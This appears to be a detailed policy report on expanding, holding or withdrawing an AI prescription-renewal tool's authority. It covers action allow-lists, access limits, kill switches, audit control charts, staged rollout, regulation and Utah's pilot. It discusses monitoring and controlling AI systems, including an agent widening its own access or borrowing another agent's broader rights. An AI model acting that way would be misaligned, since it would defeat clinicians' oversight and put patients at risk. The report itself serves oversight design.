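A scope statement can't stop software by itself, so the clinics also need a separate program that blocks any action not on a list of permitted ones. The renewal tool's only permitted action is sending a renewal of a listed drug at the current dose. Writing the limit into the model's instructions is a weaker safeguard, because the fault that produces a bad renewal may also keep the model from following its instructions. The drawback of a short list is that clinicians must do everything else, including harmless tasks such as switching a patient to a smaller tablet of the same drug.

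The tool's access rights should be as narrow as the list. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a coalition of US health organizations, gives the example of an agent that may only look up a patient's medications and so should hold no credentials for changing orders. An agent also shouldn't be able to widen its own access, or gain more by calling on another agent with broader rights. Narrow access breaks more often than broad access does. If the laboratory moves its results to a new system, for example, the tool can't read them until someone grants permission. After a few such breakdowns, staff may be tempted to grant access to everything.

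Under the same guide, an agent needs at least human approval before it submits a medication order, contacts a patient or does anything hard to reverse. The guide also allows medium-risk systems to carry out "pre-approved routine actions" with periodic human review. A lisinopril renewal is both a medication order and routine, so it could fall under either rule. If the approval rule applies, renewals would stay at A2. Clinics that apply the looser rule should at least make a bad renewal easy to undo.

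Quantity limits reduce the harm from each error. An unsafe 30-day renewal exposes the patient to harm for a third as long as a 90-day one. But patients then need three times as many renewals, so 2,000 a day become 6,000, with more trips to the pharmacy and more chances of a mistake. It may be best to use short supplies only in the first months after a change. A cap on the daily total, say 2,500, would stop a tool that has started sending duplicates, but it would also delay genuine requests after a long holiday.

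Delaying prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy helps less than it seems to. Suppose the clinics hold every renewal for 24 hours and audit it on the day of the decision. When the alarm sounds, staff can cancel the last 2,000 renewals, which are still on hold, and so prevent 30 of the 105 extra errors. A four-hour hold would prevent about 5. Short holds are useful mainly against faults that show up within an hour, such as a lost link to the laboratory. Holds also make patients wait, and the clinics would have to exempt anyone about to run out of tablets, leaving those patients without the protection.

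Independent rule checks can stop many errors. For example, a check might block any renewal of lisinopril after a high potassium result, using the result directly from the laboratory's system rather than the tool's summary. Fixed rules will also block some safe requests, and someone has to keep them up to date.

A rule check can also delay detection of the fault it partly corrects. If it stops two thirds of the extra errors, the error rate among prescriptions sent rises only to 1%, and the chart takes about 18 days to raise the alarm. By then the tool will have sent 36,000 renewals with about 180 extra serious errors, compared with 105 without the rule. To avoid this, the clinics should draw the audit sample from everything the tool decided to send, including what the rule blocked. The alarm then comes after three and a half days, as before, with 35 extra errors sent. Staff who watch the daily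 number of blocked renewals would probably notice even sooner, because it would rise by about 20.

All these limits also reduce the harm if someone deliberately manipulates the system.

### New versions at a few clinics first

Staged release means giving a new version to a few sites before the rest. In a group of 20 equally sized clinics, two would together handle 200 renewals a day. Auditing half of those renewals would take three and a half days to reveal a jump in the error rate to 2%, after 700 renewals and 10 or 11 extra errors. Auditing 5% would take five weeks and allow the usual 105 extra errors.

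The other 18 clinics keep the old version and serve as a comparison. If errors rise only where the new version runs, the new version is probably the cause. After two weeks without an alarm, the error rate is unlikely to have jumped to 2%, but it could have risen to 1% unnoticed. The first clinics should differ from each other, since a version that works for young patients in a city may fail in a practice where many patients have kidney disease. Releasing the new version in stages requires extra auditing and delays any improvements it brings.

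These safeguards don't work if the vendor can change the model at any time. The clinics need a version that changes only when they agree, with the previous version kept ready so that they can go back to it in minutes. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends testing every update on current data and comparing the results with both the old version's results and the vendor's published figures. The council treats the written instructions given to a language model as part of the version, because changing one sentence in them can alter the tool's behavior as much as new software can.

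Freezing a tool is risky because it also blocks security fixes and new drug warnings. Going back to the old version does not fix a fault caused by a change in the patients or their data.

The contract has to cover the vendor's suppliers too. The guide calls for advance notice of material model updates, but only for notice within 30 days when the foundation model provider changes. This tool would send 60,000 renewals in that time. The clinics should insist on advance notice of both.

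### Switching the system off

Somebody on duty must be able to stop the tool at any hour. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants more than one person to authorize a pause when the action is high-impact, which makes sense for a system whose sudden loss would endanger patients. For renewals, requiring a second person seems more harmful than helpful, because a needless pause delays some prescriptions, while waiting a day for a second signature allows another 30 serious errors. Any one clinician on duty should be able to pause the tool, and restarting it should take two people.

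*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper based partly on discussions with US health systems, recommends naming the person accountable for final safety decisions. It also recommends keeping the team that oversees a tool separate from the team that runs it, where possible. Separation is useful because people who have worked to introduce a tool have reasons to hope that an alarm is false.

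Some triggers should pause the tool without waiting for anyone:

- The control chart raises an alarm.
- No laboratory results arrive for 15 minutes during working hours.
- The tool renews a planted unsafe request of a kind it has always stopped before.
- The version running is not the approved one.
- The daily total exceeds the cap.

Once a fault is known, it would be safer to have clinicians work from the patient's record, without the tool's proposal, than to move the tool down to A2, with a physician approving each renewal. Physicians in the simulation of drafted messages missed about two thirds of the errors, so their approval would be a poor safeguard.

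The fallback, meaning the way the work is done when the system is off, needs people. At two minutes each, 2,000 renewals a day take nearly 67 hours, which is the work of more than eight full-time physicians. Sorting requests by how many tablets each patient has left can delay some of that work for a few days but not for weeks, because the patients who could wait on Monday run out on Friday. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests working out what would happen if the system were unavailable for an hour, a day, three days and a week. Even a week may be too short, since *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average time that hospitals spend on downtime procedures after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days.

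The guide also calls for staff who have shown that they can do the work to test the fallback at least once a year. An annual drill reveals a missing form or an old phone number, but it gives staff little practice. The random 5% of requests that the clinics already send to clinicians for comparison would give them 100 real cases a day to practice on.

Stopping the tool halfway through a task can itself be dangerous. For example, the tool might cancel a patient's old prescription before sending the new one. If someone stops it between the two steps, she has no prescription, and may have a message telling her that her tablets will be ready tomorrow. The guide therefore distinguishes taking a system offline from interrupting a chain of actions, which includes holding the pending steps for a person to review. The clinics should decide in advance, for each of the tool's steps, whether a stop should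 wait until the next step is finished or undo the last one. They also need a list of the tool's unfinished tasks, such as blood tests it has ordered whose results nobody else expects to read.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require providers to build the systems it classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can stop them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page specifies a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate," so the Act doesn't prescribe one design or a time limit.

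Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use the systems, such as hospitals, must give the overseers the authority, training and support they need. If an organization has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law, including medical devices. A type of system lawfully on the market by then can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

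The duty to provide a way to stop the system may also become narrower. Where product law gives equal or better protection, the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit Article 14 and some other articles, but not Article 26. According to MedTech Europe, an industry body, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices entirely into device law, but the member states' governments prevailed and both sets of rules apply. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies warned against taking medical devices out of the Act.

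### Finding and telling the affected patients

With the tool off, about 140 patients still have an unsafe prescription, and the audit has identified about 7 of them. The clinics have to find the others among 7,000 patients.

They need to know when the fault began. If an update introduced it, it began at the time of the update. Otherwise, they can estimate the start from the control chart as the last time its score was zero. In the invented run, that was just before the 45th audited case, nearly half a day after the error rate had actually risen, so it is wise to look back further than the estimate.

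Reviewing all 7,000 renewals at two minutes each would take 233 hours. If the clinics know the cause of the failure, they can search for the renewals it could have affected and review only those. For example, if the tool went wrong when a potassium result was missing, and 600 of the patients had none, the review would take 20 hours. If the clinics don't know the cause, they should begin with the patients whom an error would hurt most. Reviewing the 5% with kidney disease, or 350 people, would take less than 12 hours.

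The search depends on the tool having recorded its version, the data it read, what it did and when. The Health Sector Coordinating Council adds that an AI system should never work under a human user's account, because staff could not then tell its actions from a physician's. Article 26 will require organizations to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a drug that people take for decades, and a clinic that may need to trace harm that develops slowly should keep the logs for years.

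By then, the pharmacy probably has each unsafe renewal, and the patient's insurer and other hospitals may have it too. Another AI system there could treat it as evidence that the drug is safe for the patient. Staff should cancel the prescription with the pharmacy and send corrections to everyone who received it. They should also mark the original entry as wrong but keep it, because investigators will need it.

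A clinician should phone patients who have an unsafe prescription, explain that software sent it, and tell them what to take instead. A mass message telling all 7,000 patients to stop their tablets would probably do more harm than the fault, since 6,860 of the prescriptions were sound. Patients still waiting for a review could get a message that lists the warning signs and gives a number to call. The message should also mention the software. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and families are often the first to detect harm, but clinical AI is mostly invisible to them, so they can't connect a symptom with it unless someone tells them.

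Before anyone repairs the tool, staff should save a copy of it with its settings and logs, because the repair may erase evidence of the cause. At Duke Health in North Carolina, the form for reporting safety events has a flag for AI. When someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer from the AI governance team and the people accountable for the tool join the ordinary investigation. They record the event's cause and severity, even if it harmed nobody. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends testing a repaired system on the original benchmarks and also on data like that from the days of the failure. The original benchmarks alone may not show whether the repair worked, since the system passed them before it failed. Restoring the system's authority is a separate decision.

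### One fault in many hospitals

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of computers at once, and they crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, based on internet scans of hospital networks that were already being run for another purpose. Of the 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 were used directly in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days. The network scans can't show whether any patient was harmed.

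No AI was involved, but AI products can spread a fault in the same way. Many of them run on the same few foundation models, so a change to one model can alter a triage tool, a note writer and a renewal tool at once, in unrelated hospitals. The fault would also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a faulty model may go on producing plausible answers.

Suppose 200 separate clinics, each sending 200 renewals a day, use the same tool, and its serious error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%. Together they make 600 extra serious errors a day. Each clinic audits 10 renewals a day, so on average it finds a serious error every five days instead of every 20, and takes five weeks to raise an alarm. A few clinics will raise one much sooner by luck, but with 200 clinics monitoring separately, there is a false alarm somewhere every two weeks even when the error rate hasn't risen, so one clinic's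 alarm is weak evidence of a real rise. If the clinics pooled their 2,000 audits a day, they could detect the rise within the first day, even with an alarm threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

Radiology has begun to build such a pool. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools and can reveal trends sooner than a single hospital could spot them. ECRI's reporting network collects reports of individual errors. Hospitals may hesitate to share their failures for fear of lawsuits, and Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for hospitals that share them.

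Vendors can help by staggering their updates, which would have limited the CrowdStrike fault to a small share of the customers it affected. One advantage of a shared model is that a vendor hosting it centrally can withdraw a bad version everywhere at once, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair each computer by hand. Hospitals should record which foundation model each of their tools uses. If a hospital keeps a second vendor's product as a fallback, it should check that the two products don't run on the same foundation model.

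## Deciding whether to expand, hold or withdraw authority

After the clinics repair a faulty tool, they have to decide whether it may send prescriptions again, and with how much checking. They face a similar decision when a tool has worked well for months and someone proposes letting it do more. It helps to write the rules for these decisions in advance, because by then staff will depend on the time the tool saves and find it hard to reduce its authority.

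### The evidence for each step

The path from A1 to A3 has three steps, because a system at A3 can start with a clinician reviewing every action after it is taken and later move to review of only an audit sample.

| Step | Evidence required | Who produces it | What blocks the step | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | A silent trial on the clinic's own requests meets the error limits, and test orders reach the right patient and pharmacy | Experts who judge each request without seeing the system's decision | Physicians lack the time to read each order before approving it | Reviewers miss most planted errors or approve orders in seconds |
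| A2 to A3, with every action reviewed within a day | The upper limit on serious errors is below the maximum, after allowing for errors that reviewers miss; hand-backs and the off switch work in a drill | The clinic's reviewers and an outside evaluator who can see every case | An error could do permanent harm before anyone reversed it, or no contract settles who pays for injuries | The control chart raises an alarm, or a planted emergency gets through |
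| A3 with full review to A3 with an audit sample | Several thousand live actions meet the same limit, and calls to a sample of patients reveal no hidden harm | An evaluator whom the vendor neither chose nor pays | The audit would take too long to reveal a rise in errors | Audits fall behind, or a supplier replaces the model |

At A2, the software starts preparing orders that someone can release, which is why Liu and Liu call this step the action-enablement boundary. A wrong pharmacy address that is harmless in a recommendation can send a patient's tablets to another town when it is in a prepared order. The step is easy to underrate because a physician still approves everything.

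The rules should make it harder to expand an AI system's authority than to reduce it. Expansion requires enough cases to rule out an unacceptable error rate, while a single alarm is enough to justify a pause, because a needless pause does less harm than a missed fault.

Often the evidence will justify neither expanding nor reducing the system's authority. Suppose reviewers find 5 serious errors in 1,500 renewals. The observed rate is 0.33%, but the upper confidence limit is 0.70%, above the clinic's maximum of 0.5%. The clinic should hold the system's authority at its current level and set a date and a number of cases for the next decision. Otherwise the hold tends to become permanent, and the clinic keeps paying for reviews that nobody uses.

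How a tool regains its authority after a pause depends on why it was paused. If an investigation finds that the alarm was false, the tool can return to its old level at once. If the tool was at fault, the repaired version is new software and has to qualify for that level again. If nothing is wrong with the tool but a safeguard has lapsed, for example because two auditors have resigned, the clinic can go back to A2 until it has replaced them.

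### One change at a time

A clinic can expand a system's authority by adding an action, a group of patients or a site, or by reducing review. It should make one of these changes, keep the software the same and measure the effect before making another.

Reducing review should be the last change a clinic makes. Suppose reviewers check all 4,000 renewals in a month and find 12 serious errors. The clinic then adds patients with kidney disease and cuts review to a 5% sample in the same week. The next month, reviewers check 200 renewals and find one serious error. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%, so the clinic can't tell whether the new patients are at greater risk. With full review, it would have had the 600 patients with kidney disease it needs in about three months, if they accounted for 5% of renewals.

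Extending an AI system's authority to a new site deserves as much caution as extending it to a new drug. The second version of Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in Michigan and Atlanta, although the software was the same. One change can also increase the risk of another. For example, a missing potassium result at a new site may matter little for most patients but a great deal for those with kidney disease.

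Testing changes one at a time is slow. A large group of clinics can save time by testing two together if it randomly assigns each clinic to make neither change, only the first, only the second, or both. This shows the effect of each change and whether the two together do worse than their separate effects would predict. It needs many clinics, because cases from the same clinic resemble each other.

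### How much of the record survives an update

When a vendor updates the software, the clinic can replay old requests through the new version. Suppose experts have already judged 4,000 of these requests, and the old version made 12 serious errors on them. The new version corrects 7 of those errors but makes 4 new ones, for a total of 9. The upper limit on its serious error rate is 15.7 ÷ 4,000, or 0.39%, so the new version passes.

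A new version can agree with the old one on nearly all requests and still make too many serious errors. If the two versions make the same decision on 98% of requests, and a quarter of the changed decisions are serious errors, those errors amount to 0.5% of all requests, which is the clinic's entire limit. A language model may also answer the same request differently each time, so staff should run the old version twice on the same requests to measure how often its decisions change.

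A replay is less useful if the update changes the questions that patients answer, because the stored answers no longer fit. The clinic should also add recent requests to the replay and, as with planted requests, keep all the replayed ones hidden from the vendor.

How much evidence carries over depends on the change:

| Change | What carries over | What the clinic needs before the new version acts |
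|---|---|---|
| A correction to the list of permitted drugs | Nearly the whole record | Tests of the affected drugs and a replay |
| The developer retrains its own model | Results for decisions that stay the same | A replay, then release at a few clinics with extra audits |
| A supplier replaces the language model | The comparator, hazard list, test requests and reviewers' catch rates, but not the error counts | A new silent trial, then full review |

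Some statisticians would count each case handled by the old version as a fraction of a new case. With a weight of one quarter, 10,000 old cases with 30 serious errors would add 2,500 cases and 7.5 errors to the new version's record. But the weight is a guess about how similar the two versions are, and there is little basis for that guess when the language model has changed.

Starting again takes less work than the first time, because the clinic already has its test requests, error limits and trained experts. At 200 requests a day, another silent trial of 4,000 cases takes 20 working days.

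### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer that changes a medical device substantially may need to ask the FDA for permission again, which is impractical for software that improves every few months. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and it has three parts:

- A description of the planned changes.
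- A protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance the new version must reach and how the update will be released.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, the maker of mammography software might plan to retrain it on images from a new machine. The protocol could require testing the retrained version on 5,000 exams that the developers have never used, and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity. If the retrained version meets both minimums, the company can release it without a new application. The company cannot use the plan to release a version that fails or to make a change the plan doesn't cover.

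The planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A plan therefore probably couldn't take a product from A2 to A3, because software that acts without a physician has a different use from software that assists one. As with any FDA authorization, a hospital still has to check the new version on its own patients, by asking for the test results and replaying its own past cases.

These plans suit a company that controls its model. A company that builds on another firm's language model can't describe the next version, because the supplier decides what to change and may not disclose the training data. The company could commit to a testing protocol for each new version, but its assessment of the risks would be largely guesswork. A new general-purpose model may be better at medicine overall but phrase a warning differently, or stop asking a follow-up question that the clinic's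 safeguards depended on.

The supplier may also withdraw the old version, so the clinic can't go back to it. The vendor can reduce this risk with a contract that keeps each version available until the next one has been tested, or by running a model on its own computers. Running its own copy lets the vendor decide when the model changes, but the vendor then has to do its own security work and may fall behind newer models.

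### Licensed clinician or commercial product

Most people in this debate say authority should depend on evidence. They disagree about whether a system that acts alone resembles a clinician, who needs a license, or a product, whose seller has to prove its claims.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel favor licensing an AI system after it passes exams and then works under supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that clinicians would review the system's cases until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. The license would then cover a defined scope in the setting where it was supervised. For example, the system might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would need renewal every year or two. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states. Bergman argues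 that clinical risk depends more on how a clinic deploys a model than on the model itself, so the proposal is much closer to a scope statement than the word "license" suggests.

The Cicero Institute's model bill proposes a looser kind of provisional license. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company would receive a provisional license for two years, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional license on the basis of its own sworn statement. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency's failure to meet it isn't evidence that a system is safe.

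The AMA accepts that AI may take on clinical functions but rejects the idea of an AI physician. Its October framework, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, states that "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." A footnote defines licensure as authorization to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine." Some members wanted stricter limits. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) proposed a resolution calling for model laws against independent licenses for AI and against its use as a substitute for physicians in prescribing. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* has since set out a policy that AI can't hold a physician's license.

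The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians. In 2024 it advised physicians to use AI only to supplement their own decisions, according to Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024). It now wants physician-level standards for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, according to Landi's *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026). These are recommendations that each state board would have to adopt. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a license, according to Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

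In July, 11 organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026). They also want each renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician. At A3, a physician would then have to answer for prescriptions that no physician had seen beforehand.

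Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, rejects the comparison with clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in September that an AI agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. He wants independent checks of companies' claims and careful limits on the conditions of use. He writes that an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs on a physician's recommendation may deserve a patient's trust, but that the same agent may carry more risk if offered to the general public.

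Sharfstein's view fits the evidence on software better. A physician changes little after passing an exam, so the result remains informative for years. But a supplier can replace a language model overnight, so an annual license could describe software no longer in use. The supervised period is still the best part of the licensing proposal, and a clinic can require one without calling the system a trainee. A license would also identify someone accountable for the system, which ordinary product approval does less clearly for a hospital's own decisions.

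### Utah's four models

Utah already runs a pilot of automated prescription renewals and is considering what permanent rules might look like. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, state officials list four "long-term regulatory hypotheses" and ask the board to help evaluate them. The gaps in the last column are not from the slides.

| Model | How it would work | Main gap |
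|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | The AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | One physician can't meaningfully oversee thousands of actions a day |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency," and the state's licensing division enforces the rules | The record may not apply after a change of model |
| Clinical trials | Structured, monitored trials supply the evidence | A trial ends, and patients and software keep changing |
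| Lifecycle management | Overseers watch for harm, drift and bias for as long as the model is in use | Monitoring alone doesn't settle when the AI may start |

The models could work in sequence. A physician could first oversee the system while clinicians review every action, then a trial could test whether the system is ready for less review, and lifecycle monitoring could follow. Finding enough people to do this would be difficult. The officials also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, and each approval would add another system to monitor.

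### The argument from delay

People who want to expand AI's authority faster point out that patients are already suffering from a lack of care. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only systems acting with little or no supervision add real capacity. SB 903, a bill that California's legislature sent to the governor in September, would let AI score a mental health questionnaire but require a licensed professional to approve any judgment about what the score means. Before the final amendments, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that this requirement put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening.

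This argument can be correct, but it needs data on how long patients wait, how much harm that does, and how much of the wait the system would remove. Suppose that among 10,000 renewal requests, 500 patients run out of tablets for an average of 10 days, a total of 5,000 days without treatment. If each day carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm, the delays cause 0.5 cases of severe harm. A tool at A3 would end the delays but make serious errors in 0.5% of requests, compared with 0.3% for physicians. That is 20 extra errors, and if 1 in 50 of them causes severe harm, the tool adds 0.4 cases.

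The tool comes out slightly ahead, but small changes in the facts can reverse the result:

| Situation | Severe harm avoided | Severe harm added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients wait 10 days | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| They wait only 4 days | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Half of them lack a recent blood test, so the tool hands back their requests | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Using the tool at A2 has already cut the wait to 2 days | 0.1 | 0.4 |
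| 2,000 patients wait 60 days | 12 | 0.4 |

The situation in the third row is probably common. People who struggle to see a clinician are less likely to have recent test results, so a cautious tool may help them least. The fourth row is a reason to try A2 first. If a physician needs six minutes for an ordinary renewal and two for one that the tool has prepared, the same physician can handle three times as many renewals. That won't work for a long consultation, where Bergman's point about capacity is stronger.

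TechNet's argument also fails if the clinician's check isn't what causes the wait. If a patient waits six weeks for a therapist and a professional needs five minutes to interpret a questionnaire, removing that step barely shortens the wait. The argument has merit if nobody is available to interpret the questionnaire for two weeks.

A sound case for delegation doesn't by itself justify skipping the trial. A trial of 4,000 requests would delay the benefit in the first row by 20 working days, which would lead to 0.04 more cases of severe harm. But if the tool's real error rate is 2%, letting it act on those requests would cause 68 more serious errors than physicians would make, and about 1.4 cases of severe harm, while preventing only 0.2. On these figures, skipping the trial makes sense only if the chance of such a high error rate is below about 1 in 30, and few clinics could be that sure about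 untested software.

The last row is different because, with 60-day waits, even the bad tool would prevent more harm than it caused. The clinic should therefore start at once and have clinicians elsewhere review every action afterwards. The permission should end when the wait becomes short. Angus (2025) concludes in a report from a *JAMA* summit on AI that whether AI improves health for all will depend heavily on quickly producing robust knowledge of its effects. Faster testing is an obvious first step where delay is a concern.

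### Who pays, who sees the data and who is liable

Nearly everyone involved in a step up in authority has something to gain or lose. The vendor wants sales, the clinic wants its physicians' time back, and the AMA represents people whose income the software could reduce. Nonalgorithmic notes that a co-founder of the technology company Palantir founded the Cicero Institute, and argues that the model bill's cap on damages and limits on regulation serve AI companies. Utah's advisory group on health care AI includes a partner at an investment firm, SpringTide Ventures, along with academics and clinicians. Members should disclose their holdings and stay out of decisions that affect those holdings, although having an interest doesn't show that anyone's argument is wrong.

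A clinic can afford to gather the evidence for a single step. Checking 4,000 cases at two minutes each takes about 133 hours, or about $20,000 at $150 an hour. If the vendor pays instead, the money should go through the clinic or the state, which should choose the evaluator and agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they are.

The evaluator needs the raw cases, including the requests that the system handed back, and the software version for each. With only a summary, the evaluator may not be able to tell which cases the vendor left out. Utah has added third-party validation of the data reported in its renewal pilot. The AMA's existing policy, reproduced in Tyroch's resolution, is that developers should disclose their validation evidence and conflicts of interest. The AMA also opposes payment for any system whose contract forbids users to talk about flaws or patient harm.

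Liability changes between A2 and A3 because there is no longer an approving physician who can be asked to explain a decision. Nonalgorithmic reports that in October the AMA proposed dividing responsibility by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the AI's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians only for judgments they can meaningfully exercise. Under that principle, a physician who audits 5% of renewals shouldn't be liable for the other 95%. Under older AMA policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI must also accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The Cicero Institute's bill would protect the physician a company names as medical director from automatic liability for the AI's output, leaving injured patients to pursue the company.

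A vendor's willingness to pay for injuries is also a test of its claims. Suppose a vendor advertises fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 renewals. If 1 in 50 of those errors causes an injury, and an injury costs $500,000, the expected cost is less than $1 per renewal. Insurance would cost more than that, because insurers charge for uncertainty and overhead. But a vendor that refuses to cover injuries even for several times the expected cost may not believe its own error rate, and the clinic should keep the system at A2 until the vendor explains its refusal.

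## Prescription renewals in Utah: a permission granted in stages

Utah was the first US state to authorize an AI system to renew prescriptions by itself, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Officials signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the first renewals followed in December, The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported. The plan was to loosen physicians' checks in three phases. The agreement and some of the results are public, so readers can compare each step with the evidence for it.

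### From the request to the pharmacy

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, a renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside verification company, so she can't collect extra refills under several accounts.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
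3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
4. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or new illnesses. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, and whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for.
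5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician licensed in Utah.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. The system must hand over cases with conflicting information or signs of a complication. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. The agreement doesn't specify that number or set a time limit for a physician to accept a case.

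The original list had 192 entries, many of them harmless, such as vitamin E and melatonin. It also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It excluded controlled substances, and the company chose to leave out injected drugs. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, which leaves 190.

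### Three phases without a passing mark

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

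None of these benchmarks includes a number. Under the text of Doctronic's agreement, an 80% agreement rate would meet them as well as a 99% rate would, and the phases advance by count. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the office must approve a move to phase two, and that pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate first. Officials can refuse a weak system, but because Doctronic's agreement sets no rate, they would have to decide what counts as weak after seeing the results.

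The benchmarks are also poorly chosen. They omit serious errors and harm to patients, although the company must report any harm it learns of. One benchmark is the share of requests that the AI approves, but a system that renewed everything would score 100%. This benchmark is hard to reconcile with the office's statement that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases.

### Patients in total or renewals per drug group

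Reports differ on what the 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) describes it as the first 250 patients, which matches the signed agreement. In January, Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals per medication category, and Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 in each drug class.

The state has since changed the rule. According to the office, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The January reports are therefore closer to the current rule than the contract in force when the pilot began.

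The new rule is much safer because it requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly allergy tablets could have let the system renew blood thinners without prior review. If the groups match the drug list's nine classes, phase one now covers 2,250 renewals. But a group can still include drugs with very different risks. Rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, is in the same class as aspirin, so most of that class's 250 renewals could be for aspirin.

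By the rule of three, if 250 renewals produce no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 are also clean, that upper bound falls to 0.24%. A group would need 600 clean renewals to meet the 0.5% limit in the earlier examples, so the system would start sending prescriptions by itself before meeting that limit. A single serious error in the first 250 would raise the upper bound to 1.9%. These figures assume that renewals are independent, but some patients return for a second or third drug.

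Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fortune and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both describe a check of 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The office's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention this requirement, so it presumably still applies. If reviewers checked only a tenth, they would see about 100 cases instead of 1,000. If they found no errors in those or the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.86%, more than three times the upper limit with full review.

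At the pilot's present size, the phase three sample of 5–10% would be only three to seven cases a month. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most 67 a month on average. The control chart described earlier needs about 350 audited cases to detect a rise in serious errors from 0.5% to 2%, which would take more than four years even at seven cases a month. Until volume grows, the state should keep reviewing every renewal, which would take little more than two hours a month at two minutes each.

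### What the company had shown beforehand

Doctronic's application relied on a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care visits by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%, or all but four. Expert reviewers judged the AI's diagnosis to be better in 36.1% of the roughly 95 cases where the two differed. Both of Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study.

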